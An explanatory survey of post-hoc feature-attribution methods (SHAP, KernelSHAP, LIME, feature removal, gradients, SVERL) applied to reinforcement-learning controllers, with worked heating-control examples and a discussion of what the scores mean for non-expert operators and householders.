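# SHAP, LIME and feature importance for reinforcement-learning controllers, and what non-experts can do with them

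## Learned controllers and explanations made after training

SHAP and LIME are methods for estimating how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to one of its outputs. Data scientists first used them on models that classify or predict, such as those that score loan applications. Since about 2019, researchers have also applied them to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. These controllers may run traffic lights, robots or heating plants. The output is usually a bar chart or a list of numbers, with one value for each sensor reading. Researchers have done much less work on whether this output helps people who have not studied machine learning.

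### A heating controller

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that ran the heating of an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. A heat pump warms water, and pipes under the floors carry it round the house. Every 30 minutes the controller receives a set of readings and chooses an *action*, which consists of the water temperature and whether the valve for each heating zone is open or shut.

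The readings at one moment make up the *state*, and each reading is a *feature*. In Madrid the features are the temperature, humidity and thermostat setting of every zone, the weather outside (temperature, humidity, wind, direct sun), the heat pump's outlet temperature and electricity use, and the hour, day and month. Strictly, the state is everything that affects what happens next, and a controller observes only part of it. For example, showers taken with the bathroom door open sent damp air through the Madrid house, but no reading shows whether the door is open. Papers on explanation mostly use "state" for what the controller observes, and this section does the same.

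After each action comes a *reward*, a single number. The Madrid team built theirs as a penalty with two parts:

$$r = -\,\omega\,\lambda_P\,\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+C}} \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_C\,C$$

P is the heat pump's power draw, and C is how far the zones are outside their comfort bands, in degrees, on average. The two λ factors bring watts and degrees to a comparable scale, and ω sets the weight of energy relative to comfort (0.75 for this house). The square root reduces the energy penalty when people are uncomfortable. If the zones are off by 3 °C on average, a given power draw is penalised half as much as when every zone is within its band, so training favours using energy to heat a cold house.

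Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the total reward from a moment onward, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, for example, a reward that arrives a day (48 steps) later still counts about 62% as much as an immediate one. Giving this much weight to later rewards is essential for a heated floor, because the floor warms and cools so slowly that most of an action's effect comes well after it.

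Training produces a *policy*, a rule that takes a state and outputs an action or, in some cases, a probability for each possible action. Many training algorithms also produce a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return from a given state. The team trained the Madrid policy on 200 simulated heating seasons in a computer model of the house, then installed it without further training.

A conventional heating controller often follows a heating curve, which gives one water temperature for each outdoor temperature, and any installer can read it. The Madrid policy is a neural network. It multiplies the readings by learned weights, adds the results, passes the sums through a non-linear function and repeats this over several layers. An engineer can print out every weight and still not understand the policy, because no weight represents a rule such as "shut the living-room valve when the sun is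 on the glass" and the effect of any one reading depends on all the others. Manjavacas and colleagues consider this opacity a primary drawback of the approach.

### Explaining a finished model

One way to make a learned controller understandable is to train a policy that is simple enough to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) uses a decision tree as its policy, a branching series of tests on the readings that ends in an action. The other way is to keep the neural network and compute an explanation from it after training, without changing it. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*, and SHAP and LIME both produce one when applied to neural policies.

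Post-hoc explanation lets people keep a controller that works, but the explanation is separate from the controller and can be wrong about it. A readable tree avoids this problem because the tree is the policy, though it can grow too large for anyone to follow. In an intermediate approach, researchers train a tree or some other simple *surrogate* to imitate the network and then read the surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate.

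An explanation can be *local*, covering one decision in one state, or *global*, covering the policy as a whole. SHAP and LIME explain a single output with *feature scores*, one number for each feature's part in that output. *Feature importance* summarizes a feature's influence over many states, for instance as the average size of its scores. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses both local and global explanations for an industrial compressed-air system. It averages SHAP scores over many inputs to find the readings that matter consistently, and charts a single decision separately when an engineer wants to check an odd case.

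Global and local explanations are easy to confuse, and doing so causes harm. The SHAP analysis of the Madrid policy is global. Indoor temperatures, humidity and the time variables rank highest, direct sun ranks above outdoor temperature, and wind contributes very little. The family cannot learn from this ranking why the bedroom valve shut on a particular afternoon. Averaging can also hide a reading that rarely matters but is decisive when it does. A frost sensor that changes the action on three nights a year would rank near the bottom, so it would be a bad mistake for an operator to assume that low-ranked sensors could safely fail.

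In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants according to what each one adds. By the 2000s, researchers were applying the rule to statistical models, with features in place of participants. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a simple model to the outputs near one input and takes each feature's score from that simple model. Lundberg and Lee followed in 2017 with SHAP, which approximates Shapley's values for machine-learning models. In 2019 Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla used SHAP on a learned traffic-signal controller, and Dethise, Canini and Kandula used LIME on a program that picks the quality of streamed video. *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (2020) reported that most attempts to interpret learned controllers in transport relied on SHAP, but it cited only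 two. In literature up to 2024, Saulières found 13 works that explain a controller's single actions with SHAP and three that do so with LIME. In machine learning generally, LIME is still among the most prominent methods of its kind, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), which also lists known problems with its stability and its *fidelity* (how closely an explanation matches the model).

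### What changes when the model is a controller

SHAP and LIME were developed for models that take one case and return one answer. When a bank's model scores an applicant, the score doesn't change the next applicant's case. A controller's decisions, however, affect the situations it has to handle later. If the valve shuts at noon, the floor is cooler at three, and the controller has to decide what to do from there. The reason for an action may therefore lie in the future. For example, it makes sense to heat at five in the morning because people get up at seven. A feature score for that action can only point to something in the present state, such as the hour, so it may be correct and still leave out the purpose of the heating.

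*SPOTting the Future* (2026) makes this complaint about SHAP in a simulated traffic junction, where a human operator receives the controller's recommendation and must decide whether to follow or override it. Its case study includes a disruption, designed to expose this weakness, in which scores for a single moment miss warning signs that develop over time. The case study therefore shows that the gap exists but gives little evidence of how often an operator would encounter it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) address the same problem theoretically. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values on controllers left out the outcomes of behaviour, such as the return a controller goes on to collect, and that outcomes are perhaps what most distinguishes control from ordinary prediction.

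The readings are also correlated. Sun, outdoor temperature, hour and month are all related, and damp air drifts from one room to the next. Loan data have correlated features too, such as income and rent, but in a heated house the controller causes some of the correlation, since the water temperature it chose earlier affects the room temperatures it reads now. These correlations can make feature scores misleading, because a common way to score a feature is to swap in other values for it while holding the rest fixed. As Beechey and colleagues point out, treating dependent features as independent produces combinations that cannot occur. In Madrid, that could mean full sun at two in the morning. Training did not prepare the network for such a state, so its output there is a poor guide to how it behaves in real ones.

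The number of outputs is a more mundane difficulty. The main description of the Madrid house gives seven zones, though one caption gives thirteen. With seven zones, the policy takes in 34 readings and sets eight outputs at once (seven valves and the water temperature). A complete local explanation of one half-hourly decision therefore has 272 scores, one for each pair of reading and output. That makes about 13,000 scores a day, so somebody has to choose which to show.

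The scores explain the controller's command, but the equipment does not always carry it out. The Madrid valves were controlled through wireless relays that sometimes lost their connection, and a valve could then stay in its old position until the next decision half an hour later. Even a perfect explanation of the policy would not help a resident understand why a room was cold during that half-hour.

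### Who wants the explanation, and for what

Manjavacas and colleagues write that heating control needs explanations for both system operators and end users. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, divide the audience for explanations into developers or AI researchers, domain experts, and lay users, and propose a different explanation for each group.

The *specialist* has training in machine learning and mostly wants to debug. The Madrid team found that humidity behaved differently in the real house than in the simulation, traced part of the difference to those showers, and had to extend the building model. Their chart ranks humidity among the policy's main drivers, which gives a specialist good reason to treat such a mismatch as urgent.

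A *domain expert*, such as a heating engineer or traffic-junction operator, knows the plant or the task but not machine learning. They supervise the controller and sometimes override it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes such engineers using explanations to keep a system reliable and to troubleshoot unexpected behaviour. Simplifying everything for them would be a mistake. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) warns that domain experts may take offence at an explanation that is too simple, and gives the example of a doctor who prefers a precise diagnosis to a vague one.

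The *lay user* knows neither field but has to live with the device. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists transparency, trust, bias and privacy among the design goals for novices. A householder has a more practical goal, which is to know whether adjusting the thermostat will help. Underfloor heating responds slowly, so people who feel no change tend to adjust the setting again, which can waste heat and work against the policy. The Madrid team advised the occupants about this and reports that it had difficulty getting them to follow the advice consistently.

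"Non-expert" here means anyone without machine-learning training, whether a domain expert or a lay user. The methods were mostly not designed for either group. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) observes that explanation algorithms were often developed without a particular setting in mind, or mainly to help developers and researchers inspect their own models.

### Three separate questions

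Suppose the scores for one half-hour rank direct sun first among the reasons for shutting the living-room valve. One can ask three questions about this explanation. Is it true of the controller, meaning did the sun reading have that influence on the command? Does the reader understand it, or mistake it, for example, for a measurement of how much the sun warmed the room? Does the reader then act better, by leaving the thermostat alone on a bright day or by overriding the controller when the sun sensor has plainly failed?

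An explanation can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. A false score can be clear and convincing, and the clearer it is, the more harm it may do. A householder may understand a true score and still have nothing to do about it. The Madrid occupants received advice in words and no SHAP chart, so their case does not test feature scores, but it suggests that giving people correct information about a heating system does not necessarily change how they use it.

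The three questions also need different evidence. Researchers can check on a computer whether an explanation is true to the controller, but they need people to test whether readers understand it and can act on it. Saulières reviewed 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which 55 included a user study. Even a user study may measure only whether participants liked the explanation, which does not answer any of the three questions.

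## Computing feature scores with SHAP, LIME and feature removal

One way to find out how much a reading matters is to remove it and see what the controller does. A neural network needs a number for every reading, so another value has to replace the one removed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, are variations on this idea. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they examine, and how they turn the results into one number per feature, so SHAP and LIME can give the same reading different scores even when both are calculated correctly.

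### A constructed example

The controller in this example is invented. It sets heating power in kilowatts from three readings:

$$\text{power} = 1.0 + 0.5\,d\,(1+o) - 0.6\,p$$

Here d is how many degrees the room is below its setpoint, o is 1 if someone is home and 0 if not, and p is 1 if the electricity price is high and 0 if it is low. When someone is home, the controller responds twice as strongly to cold. A high price cuts power by 0.6 kW whatever the other readings are. Learned policies are more complex than this formula, but a reader can check every score here by hand.

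Suppose the room is 2 degrees too cold, someone is home and the price is high. The controller then asks for 2.4 kW. For comparison, take a reference state in which all three readings are zero, where it asks for 1.0 kW. (A different reference would give different scores.) To treat a reading as unknown, replace it with its reference value. With three readings there are eight combinations:

| Readings treated as known | Power (kW) |
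|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| d | 2.0 |
| o | 1.0 |
| p | 0.4 |
| d and o | 3.0 |
| d and p | 1.4 |
| o and p | 0.4 |
| d, o and p | 2.4 |

### Shapley values

The calculation starts from the reference state and reveals the readings one at a time, recording how much the power changes at each step. The change can depend on the order: d adds 1.0 kW if it comes before o, because the controller still treats the home as empty, and 2.0 kW if it comes after. A reading's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Here d comes before o in three of the six orders, so its score is +1.5. Occupancy adds nothing when it comes before d, since there is no cold to respond to, and 1.0 kW when it comes after, so its score is +0.5. Price lowers the power by 0.6 kW in every order, so its score is −0.6. The three scores add up to 1.4 kW, the difference in power between the actual state and the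 reference.

In general, for n features that form a set F, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

C is a subset of the features other than i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature i is added to C. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in C come before i.

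Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Beechey and colleagues restate them for policies:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with every feature known and the output with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset of the others get the same score.
- Nullity: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
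- Linearity: if a controller follows one policy 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, each feature's score is the same 70:30 mix of its scores under the two policies.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Giving every feature an equal share of the difference satisfies those three but still gives credit to a feature that does nothing.

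These axioms define fairness in a way that can produce odd-looking results. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. Similarly, a sensor whose readings barely change can get a large score if those small changes alter the controller's decision.

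The formula takes a long time to compute because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and the output for each subset is itself an average over many possible states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) therefore gives the computation for one exact explanation as proportional to 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. The Madrid heating policy takes in 34 readings, so there are about 17 billion subsets. At a million queries a second and with a single reference state, one explanation would take almost five hours, but the controller makes a new decision every half hour.

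### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a way to estimate all the scores together from a sample of subsets. Their method, KernelSHAP, works on any model that one can query:

1. Draw a sample of feature subsets.
2. For each subset, build artificial states that combine the actual values of the features in the subset with values from the reference data for the rest.
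3. Run the policy on these states and average its outputs for each subset.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the average output from which features were known. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fit in step 4 does not treat all subsets equally. A subset C has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}$$

The weight is largest for subsets in which almost none or almost all of the readings are known. With 34 readings, the subsets with one known reading have nearly nine times the total weight of those with 17. The formula gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight, which in practice forces the linear model to match both outputs exactly. The scores therefore add up to the difference between these two outputs, even when few subsets are sampled. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses these weights and includes every subset.

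In the heating example, the six subsets between empty and full all have the same weight, and the regression gives +1.5, +0.5 and −0.6 as before. The fitted model is wrong about four of the six, because a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce a response to cold that depends on who is home. For example, it predicts 2.5 kW for d alone, where the controller gives 2.0. The Shapley values are the best fit that adds up to 1.4 kW, but they do not reliably predict what the controller would do if some readings changed.

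*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) gives an idea of the computing time, though for an income classifier rather than a controller. With 12 features, 1,500 sampled subsets and 40 reference rows, each explanation needed about 60,000 model evaluations and took roughly 2.5 seconds. That would be fast enough for a heating plant but much too slow to explain each action of a robot as it moves.

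Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, is one of the faster versions for people who can look inside the network. It computes scores for the network's simple components and passes them backwards through the layers. It is quick because it treats the features as independent and the network as approximately linear. KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP are both common in work on controllers. Saulières lists 13 works that explain single actions with SHAP, of which five use KernelSHAP and five use Deep SHAP.

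Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL instead trains a second neural network to predict the Shapley values for any state and action, so most of the computation happens once, during training. The predictions may not add up to the correct total, so FastSVERL divides the difference equally among the features. This corrects the total but also gives a small score to features that did nothing. FastSVERL suits reinforcement learning partly because the second network can keep training as the policy changes, whereas sampling would have to start again from scratch.

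### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, look for a simple model that behaves like the complicated one near a single input. For a controller, LIME generates a few thousand variations of the current state and runs the policy on each. It then gives each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the actual state, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. In symbols, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

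$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here x is the actual state, z is a variation of it, and z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of which features kept their original values. The policy's output is f(z), D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features in the explanation.

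KernelSHAP looks a lot like LIME because Lundberg and Lee built it from LIME's regression. They replaced LIME's weights and penalty, which they describe as heuristic choices, with the ones that produce Shapley values.

The weights affect the scores even in the heating example. Suppose LIME tries each of the eight combinations once and halves the weight for every reading it removes. The scores are then +1.67 for d, +0.67 for occupancy and −0.6 for price. They add up to about 1.73, not 1.4, and occupancy ranks above price. If the weight falls by less than a third for each removed reading, price ranks above occupancy, as it does with Shapley values. If a user leaves σ at the software's default, that default determines which of the two ranks higher.

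For tables of numbers, such as sensor readings, LIME can also vary the values instead of switching features on and off. Its coefficients are then slopes. In the example, the local slope for d is 1.0 kW per degree as long as the home stays occupied. It would be 0.5 in an empty home, so if LIME's variations also change the occupancy, the fitted slope lies between the two. The slope measures how the controller would respond to one more degree of cold. It has a different unit from a Shapley value and is not a share of the 1.4 kW.

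LIME scores also depend on software settings, so two engineers could both report "the LIME score for room temperature" and mean different things. As Patel explains, the usual LIME program by default sorts each continuous reading into four ranges and scores whether the reading falls in its range. With that option off, the coefficients are slopes per standard deviation of the training data.

The linear model can also fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the model being explained may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful to it. This could happen with a policy that opens a valve abruptly at some temperature. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variations and showing it to the user. In Patel's tests, the median linear model accounted for about 55% of the weighted variation in the classifier's output, and a fifth accounted for less than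 half.

### Feature removal

The simplest approach removes one feature at a time from the full state and records the change in output. In the heating example, setting d to its reference value lowers the power from 2.4 to 0.4 kW, so d scores +2.0. By the same method, occupancy scores +1.0 and price scores −0.6.

| Method | d | o | p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
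| LIME, on/off version, weight halved per removal | +1.67 | +0.67 | −0.6 | 1.73 |
| Removing one feature at a time | +2.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

Price has the second-largest score with Shapley values, while occupancy has the second-largest with removal. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the controller supplies an extra 1.0 kW only when the room is cold *and* someone is home. Removal counts the full 1.0 kW towards both temperature and occupancy, so its scores add up to more than 1.4 kW. Shapley values split it equally, with 0.5 kW for each. Removal gives the right answer for what would happen if everyone left the house now, because the power would fall by the full 1.0 kW. Someone who wants to divide the 1.4 kW among the readings needs the Shapley values.

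Removing one feature at a time can also understate a feature's importance. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that reaches a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. In one version of the example, either piece of information is enough for the car to turn right, and with neither it picks a side at random. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. Their Shapley values are 0.25 each, which add up to the rise in the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. Plants often have backup sensors, and removing one at a time could make both sensors in a pair look useless.

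To get a global score, an engineer can shuffle one reading's values across many recorded states and measure how much the actions change. This method, called permutation importance, keeps the reading's overall distribution but breaks its link with the other readings.

Another form of feature removal is to retrain the controller without the feature. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* for controllers that charge and discharge a battery in an office building with solar panels. They trained controllers with several learning algorithms, left out one feature at a time, and compared the profit with that of the building's existing controller. Their best controller, trained with A2C, gained about €568 with all features. It lost €294 without the battery's state of charge, which makes sense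 because a controller can hardly manage a battery without information on how full it is.

The other results are harder to interpret. Leaving out humidity cost the A2C controller about €536, while leaving out solar generation cost it only €212. A controller trained with another algorithm, PPO, earned more without current demand, without the price and without humidity. Butt and colleagues conclude that all the features matter, but their table is hard to reconcile with that. It has one figure for each combination of algorithm and missing feature, and two training runs of the same algorithm can produce different policies, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help determine which ones are.

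Even with more runs, retraining measures how useful a reading is to a controller that has learned to do without it, not to the existing controller. Beechey and colleagues reject retraining as an explanation of a finished policy because the new policy solves a different problem and may not behave as the original would with that reading missing. Retraining suits someone who is deciding whether to buy a humidity sensor, but not an operator who wants to know why the present controller is discharging the battery.

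### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient score is the slope of the output with respect to a feature at the current state. A single backward pass through the network uses its weights to compute the slopes for all features. In the heating example, the slopes are 1.0 for d, 1.0 for occupancy and −0.6 for price. The occupancy slope is of doubtful use because it describes the effect of a small change, and a person is either at home or not.

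Gradients can mislead because they describe only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the heat pump in the example could deliver at most 2.2 kW. At 2 degrees below the setpoint, the controller would already be at that limit, so a slightly colder room would not change the power and the gradient for d would be zero. Yet warming the room to its setpoint would cut the power to 0.4 kW. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* uses gradients together with SHAP for its compressed-air controller, a sensible precaution.

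When the controller observes an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a *saliency map*. Saulières counts 32 works that do this for learned controllers, mostly on Atari games. Seven compute the map from gradients. Ten use a form of feature removal, altering parts of the image to observe how the output changes. For example, Greydanus and colleagues blurred small areas of the screen in 2018 and mapped the effect on both the policy and its value estimate. The remaining 15 read the map from *attention* layers, which learn to weight some regions of the image more than others.

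### Controllers with several actions or outputs

All these methods explain a single number, but a controller often outputs something else. If the policy assigns probabilities to a list of actions, the usual approach is to explain each action's probability separately. In the junction example, direction and distance each score +0.25 for turning right and −0.25 for turning left. Each feature's scores always sum to zero across the actions because the probabilities add up to one. LIME similarly explains each class separately. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) treats the choice of action as a classification task and gets a LIME explanation for every available action.

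Some controllers don't assign probabilities to actions. They learn a *Q-value* for each action, which predicts the return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, and they pick the action with the highest Q-value. Small changes in a reading usually leave the chosen action the same, but the Q-values vary more smoothly, which makes them easier to score. To explain why the controller preferred one action to another, one can subtract the Shapley values for the other action's Q-value from those for the preferred action's. By the linearity axiom, the results are the Shapley values for the difference between the two Q-values.

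A continuous action, such as a water temperature, is already a number. If the policy adds random variation to it, Beechey and colleagues explain the average action. They give the theory for this case but no worked example, because an example would require estimating how often the controller visits each state in a continuous range.

A policy that controls several things needs a separate set of scores for each, and these sets can be in different units, as with the Madrid policy's valves and water temperature. The extra scores add little computing time because one run of the network returns all the outputs.

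Computing SHAP scores is even harder when a controller has both image inputs and multiple actions. *ReShap* (2026) extends SILVER, an earlier method that uses Shapley values to build a readable imitation of the original policy. *ReShap* compresses each camera image into a small number of learned features, then runs SHAP on those. This makes the computation manageable, but learned features, unlike thermometer readings, don't come with names an operator would recognise.

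### What speaks for each method

One-at-a-time removal takes the least computation of the methods that work without access to the network's weights. With a single reference state, it needs 35 queries for the Madrid policy's 34 readings. LIME typically uses a few thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds for 5,000 samples on a laptop, and *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* uses LIME partly for its speed. KernelSHAP usually takes more computation because it evaluates each subset of features for every reference state. Retraining takes by far the most, since it requires a full training run for each feature.

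KernelSHAP, LIME and simple removal only require querying the controller, so a building owner could in principle use them on a sealed product from a supplier. Gradients and Deep SHAP require access to the network itself, and retraining requires the simulator or data used to train the controller.

Of these methods, only SHAP guarantees that the scores add up. This helps an engineer who wants to account for all of a 1.4 kW difference, but it does not show that the individual scores are right. In Patel's tests, the KernelSHAP scores matched the total to about 16 decimal places, which Patel notes was true by construction. Patel also had to switch off a default setting that selects features automatically, because it can set scores to exactly zero and break the additivity.

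The methods also differ in how much their scores change when rerun on the same state. Gradients and removal with a fixed reference give the same scores every time, while KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random samples. In Patel's comparison, rerunning LIME changed the score for a person's age about five times as much as rerunning KernelSHAP did, after adjusting for their different units. But KernelSHAP was given about twelve times as many model evaluations, so the comparison reflects typical settings more than the methods themselves. The three highest-ranked features usually stayed the same under both. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also finds SHAP's rankings more stable than LIME's, for decision trees among other models.

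Neither of those comparisons involves a controller, and direct comparisons on learned policies are rare. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) applies both methods to an agent trained by reinforcement learning to attack computer networks. It explains the same action, a probe of a Linux machine, after 10 and 25 rounds of training. After 10 rounds, LIME gave small scores to many features and also detected an influence from successful probes of Windows machines. The study interprets this as a sign that the agent was still exploring. LIME's linear fit could equally be the cause, and one action at two stages of training is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

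Butt and colleagues go further and reject SHAP for reinforcement learning altogether. They argue that additive scores will be unstable because a policy depends on sequences of states and actions, but they report no measurements of this. Their argument seems too strong. Many policies choose each action from the current readings alone, so at any one moment KernelSHAP can handle them like any other function. Behavior over time is a separate matter, but one can at least track how the scores change. The compressed-air study does this by computing SHAP values at every step while it sweeps the pressure and demand through a planned range.

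It is easy to check whether a controller's scores are unstable. Patel recommends running the explanation several times on the same input with different random seeds and measuring how much the scores vary. If two readings' scores differ by less than that variation, their order is meaningless.

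## Choosing the quantity to explain and the reference it is compared with

Before computing any scores, an engineer has to choose which quantity to explain, such as the controller's action or its estimate of the return, and what to substitute for the readings treated as unknown. Either choice can change a score's size and even its sign. A score that is the same on every rerun can still be irrelevant to the engineer's question. The engineer also has to choose how much reference data to use, which is mostly a tradeoff between accuracy and computing time.

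### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek examined what a Shapley value means when the model is a controller. Beechey and colleagues extended the work in 2025. Their framework, SVERL, separates three things one might want to explain. *Behaviour* is the action the controller takes, or the probability that it takes that action. *Outcome* is the result of the action, measured by the return the controller can expect to collect. *Prediction* is an estimate of that return, made by the controller's value network or by an onlooker.

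Outcome and prediction explanations are easy to confuse because both concern the return. In a prediction explanation, the reading is hidden only from the forecaster, and the controller still acts with full information. In an outcome explanation, the controller itself has to act without the reading and may do worse.

The car at the road sign, from the previous section, makes a good test case. Its trip has two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs one point and arriving earns ten, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction a left turn would lead to the destination by an equally long route. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1. Beechey and colleagues get these scores:

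| Junction | Quantity | Sign hidden | Sign visible | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First | Outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second | Outcome | 4 | 9 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second | Prediction | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

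Either reading is enough to tell which junction the car has reached, so direction and distance get equal credit in every row. At the first junction the sign makes the car turn right, so the behaviour scores are positive. The sign has no effect on the outcome, because a left turn would have done just as well. The prediction scores are negative because an onlooker who could not see the sign would expect 8.5, the average of the two junctions, and the sign shows that the car is at the farther one. It would be wrong to take the −0.25 to mean that the sign discouraged the right turn, because the sign caused that turn.

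Beechey and colleagues give a starker example from noughts and crosses, in which neither player ever makes a mistake and every game is a draw. The opponent has two noughts in a line, and the player must block the third square or lose. The outcome scores are highest for the two noughts, as one would hope. The prediction scores are zero for all nine squares, because the expected result is a draw from every position and no square helps to predict it. Those zeros are correct, but an operator who took them as reasons for the move would conclude that the board did not matter.

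The three kinds of score could differ just as much in a heated house. If the outdoor sensor reads −5 °C, its behaviour score for the water temperature would probably be positive, because cold weather calls for hotter water. Its prediction score would probably be negative, because cold days bring larger energy penalties. Its outcome score would be positive if using the reading helps the controller keep those penalties down. A householder who saw only the negative score might think the sensor was making the heating system perform worse.

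To compute an outcome score, Beechey and colleagues hide readings only in the state they are explaining. Whenever the controller is in that state, it chooses its action from the remaining readings, and in every other state it uses all of them. They then compare the expected returns for different subsets of readings. This isolates the effect of information in one state, but the score will be tiny if a single decision matters little. Controlling the heating without the sun sensor for half an hour would hardly change a season's return, even if the sensor matters a lot over a whole winter.

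The 2023 paper also defines a global version, in which the controller lacks the reading in every state. This comes closer to measuring how much a dead sensor would hurt performance. In a small grid world where the controller reads its x and y coordinates, the global scores are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. In one square of that grid, the local outcome score for y is negative. This is because the Shapley average includes the case where the controller doesn't know x, and in that case knowing y makes it more likely to choose the wrong direction. Disconnecting the y sensor still wouldn't help, because the controller already acts perfectly with both readings.

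### What earlier studies had explained

Beechey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete". Their extended paper cites eleven such works, and the criticism applies better to some than to others.

Three of the eleven papers, two on emergency control of power grids and one on traffic signals, applied SHAP to the value function. The resulting scores explain a predicted return, so it is a mistake to read them as reasons for an action. The 2023 paper shows this with four squares in two rows, where the best move is always north. The return is 8 from the far row and 9 from the near one. For a controller in the far row, the y coordinate gets a score of −0.5 for the value of going north, yet the controller would go north and get the return of 8 without knowing either coordinate.

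The paper concludes that explanations of a value function have no relation to the agent's performance or behaviour. That goes too far for controllers that pick the action with the highest Q-value, because the difference between two actions' Q-values determines which one they choose. The conclusion does hold for the score of a single value, which the example uses. The 2025 version is milder and treats prediction as legitimate to explain, as long as nobody mistakes it for something else.

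The other eight works explained the policy, and so explained behaviour. Seven of them explained the action itself, which suits a continuous action such as a motor's torque but can go wrong when the actions are numbered options. KernelSHAP averages the controller's outputs over many artificial states. If the output is a move's number, the average of move 2 and move 8 is move 5, which may be unrelated to either. With only two actions, coded −1 and +1 as in an illustration in *ReShap*, the average still indicates which action the controller favours. With more actions, the remedy is to explain each action's probability, as Rizzo and colleagues did in the remaining study, on traffic signals.

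Beechey and colleagues argue that the lack of outcome explanations in all eleven is a problem even when the behaviour scores are right. In one square of another of their grid worlds, the x coordinate adds more than y to the probability of the best action. The two contribute equally to the return, though, because x on its own also makes the worst action more likely. The larger contribution to the best action's probability therefore doesn't mean that the controller needs x more than y to do well.

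For a simulated taxi task, the same paper reported a much larger outcome score for the y coordinate than for the x coordinate. It explained that knowing y keeps the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. The explanation had seemed convincing because it considered only some of the combinations of known readings that go into a Shapley value. Since the method's inventors found a plausible reason for swapped scores, an operator reading a bar chart is likely to do the same.

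### Which reference to use

In the heating example, the reference was an empty home at its setpoint with a low price, and the scores were +1.5 for temperature, +0.5 for occupancy and −0.6 for price. If the reference home is occupied instead, the scores become +2.0, 0 and −0.6. Occupancy now matches the reference, so it explains none of the difference, and the whole response to cold is attributed to temperature.

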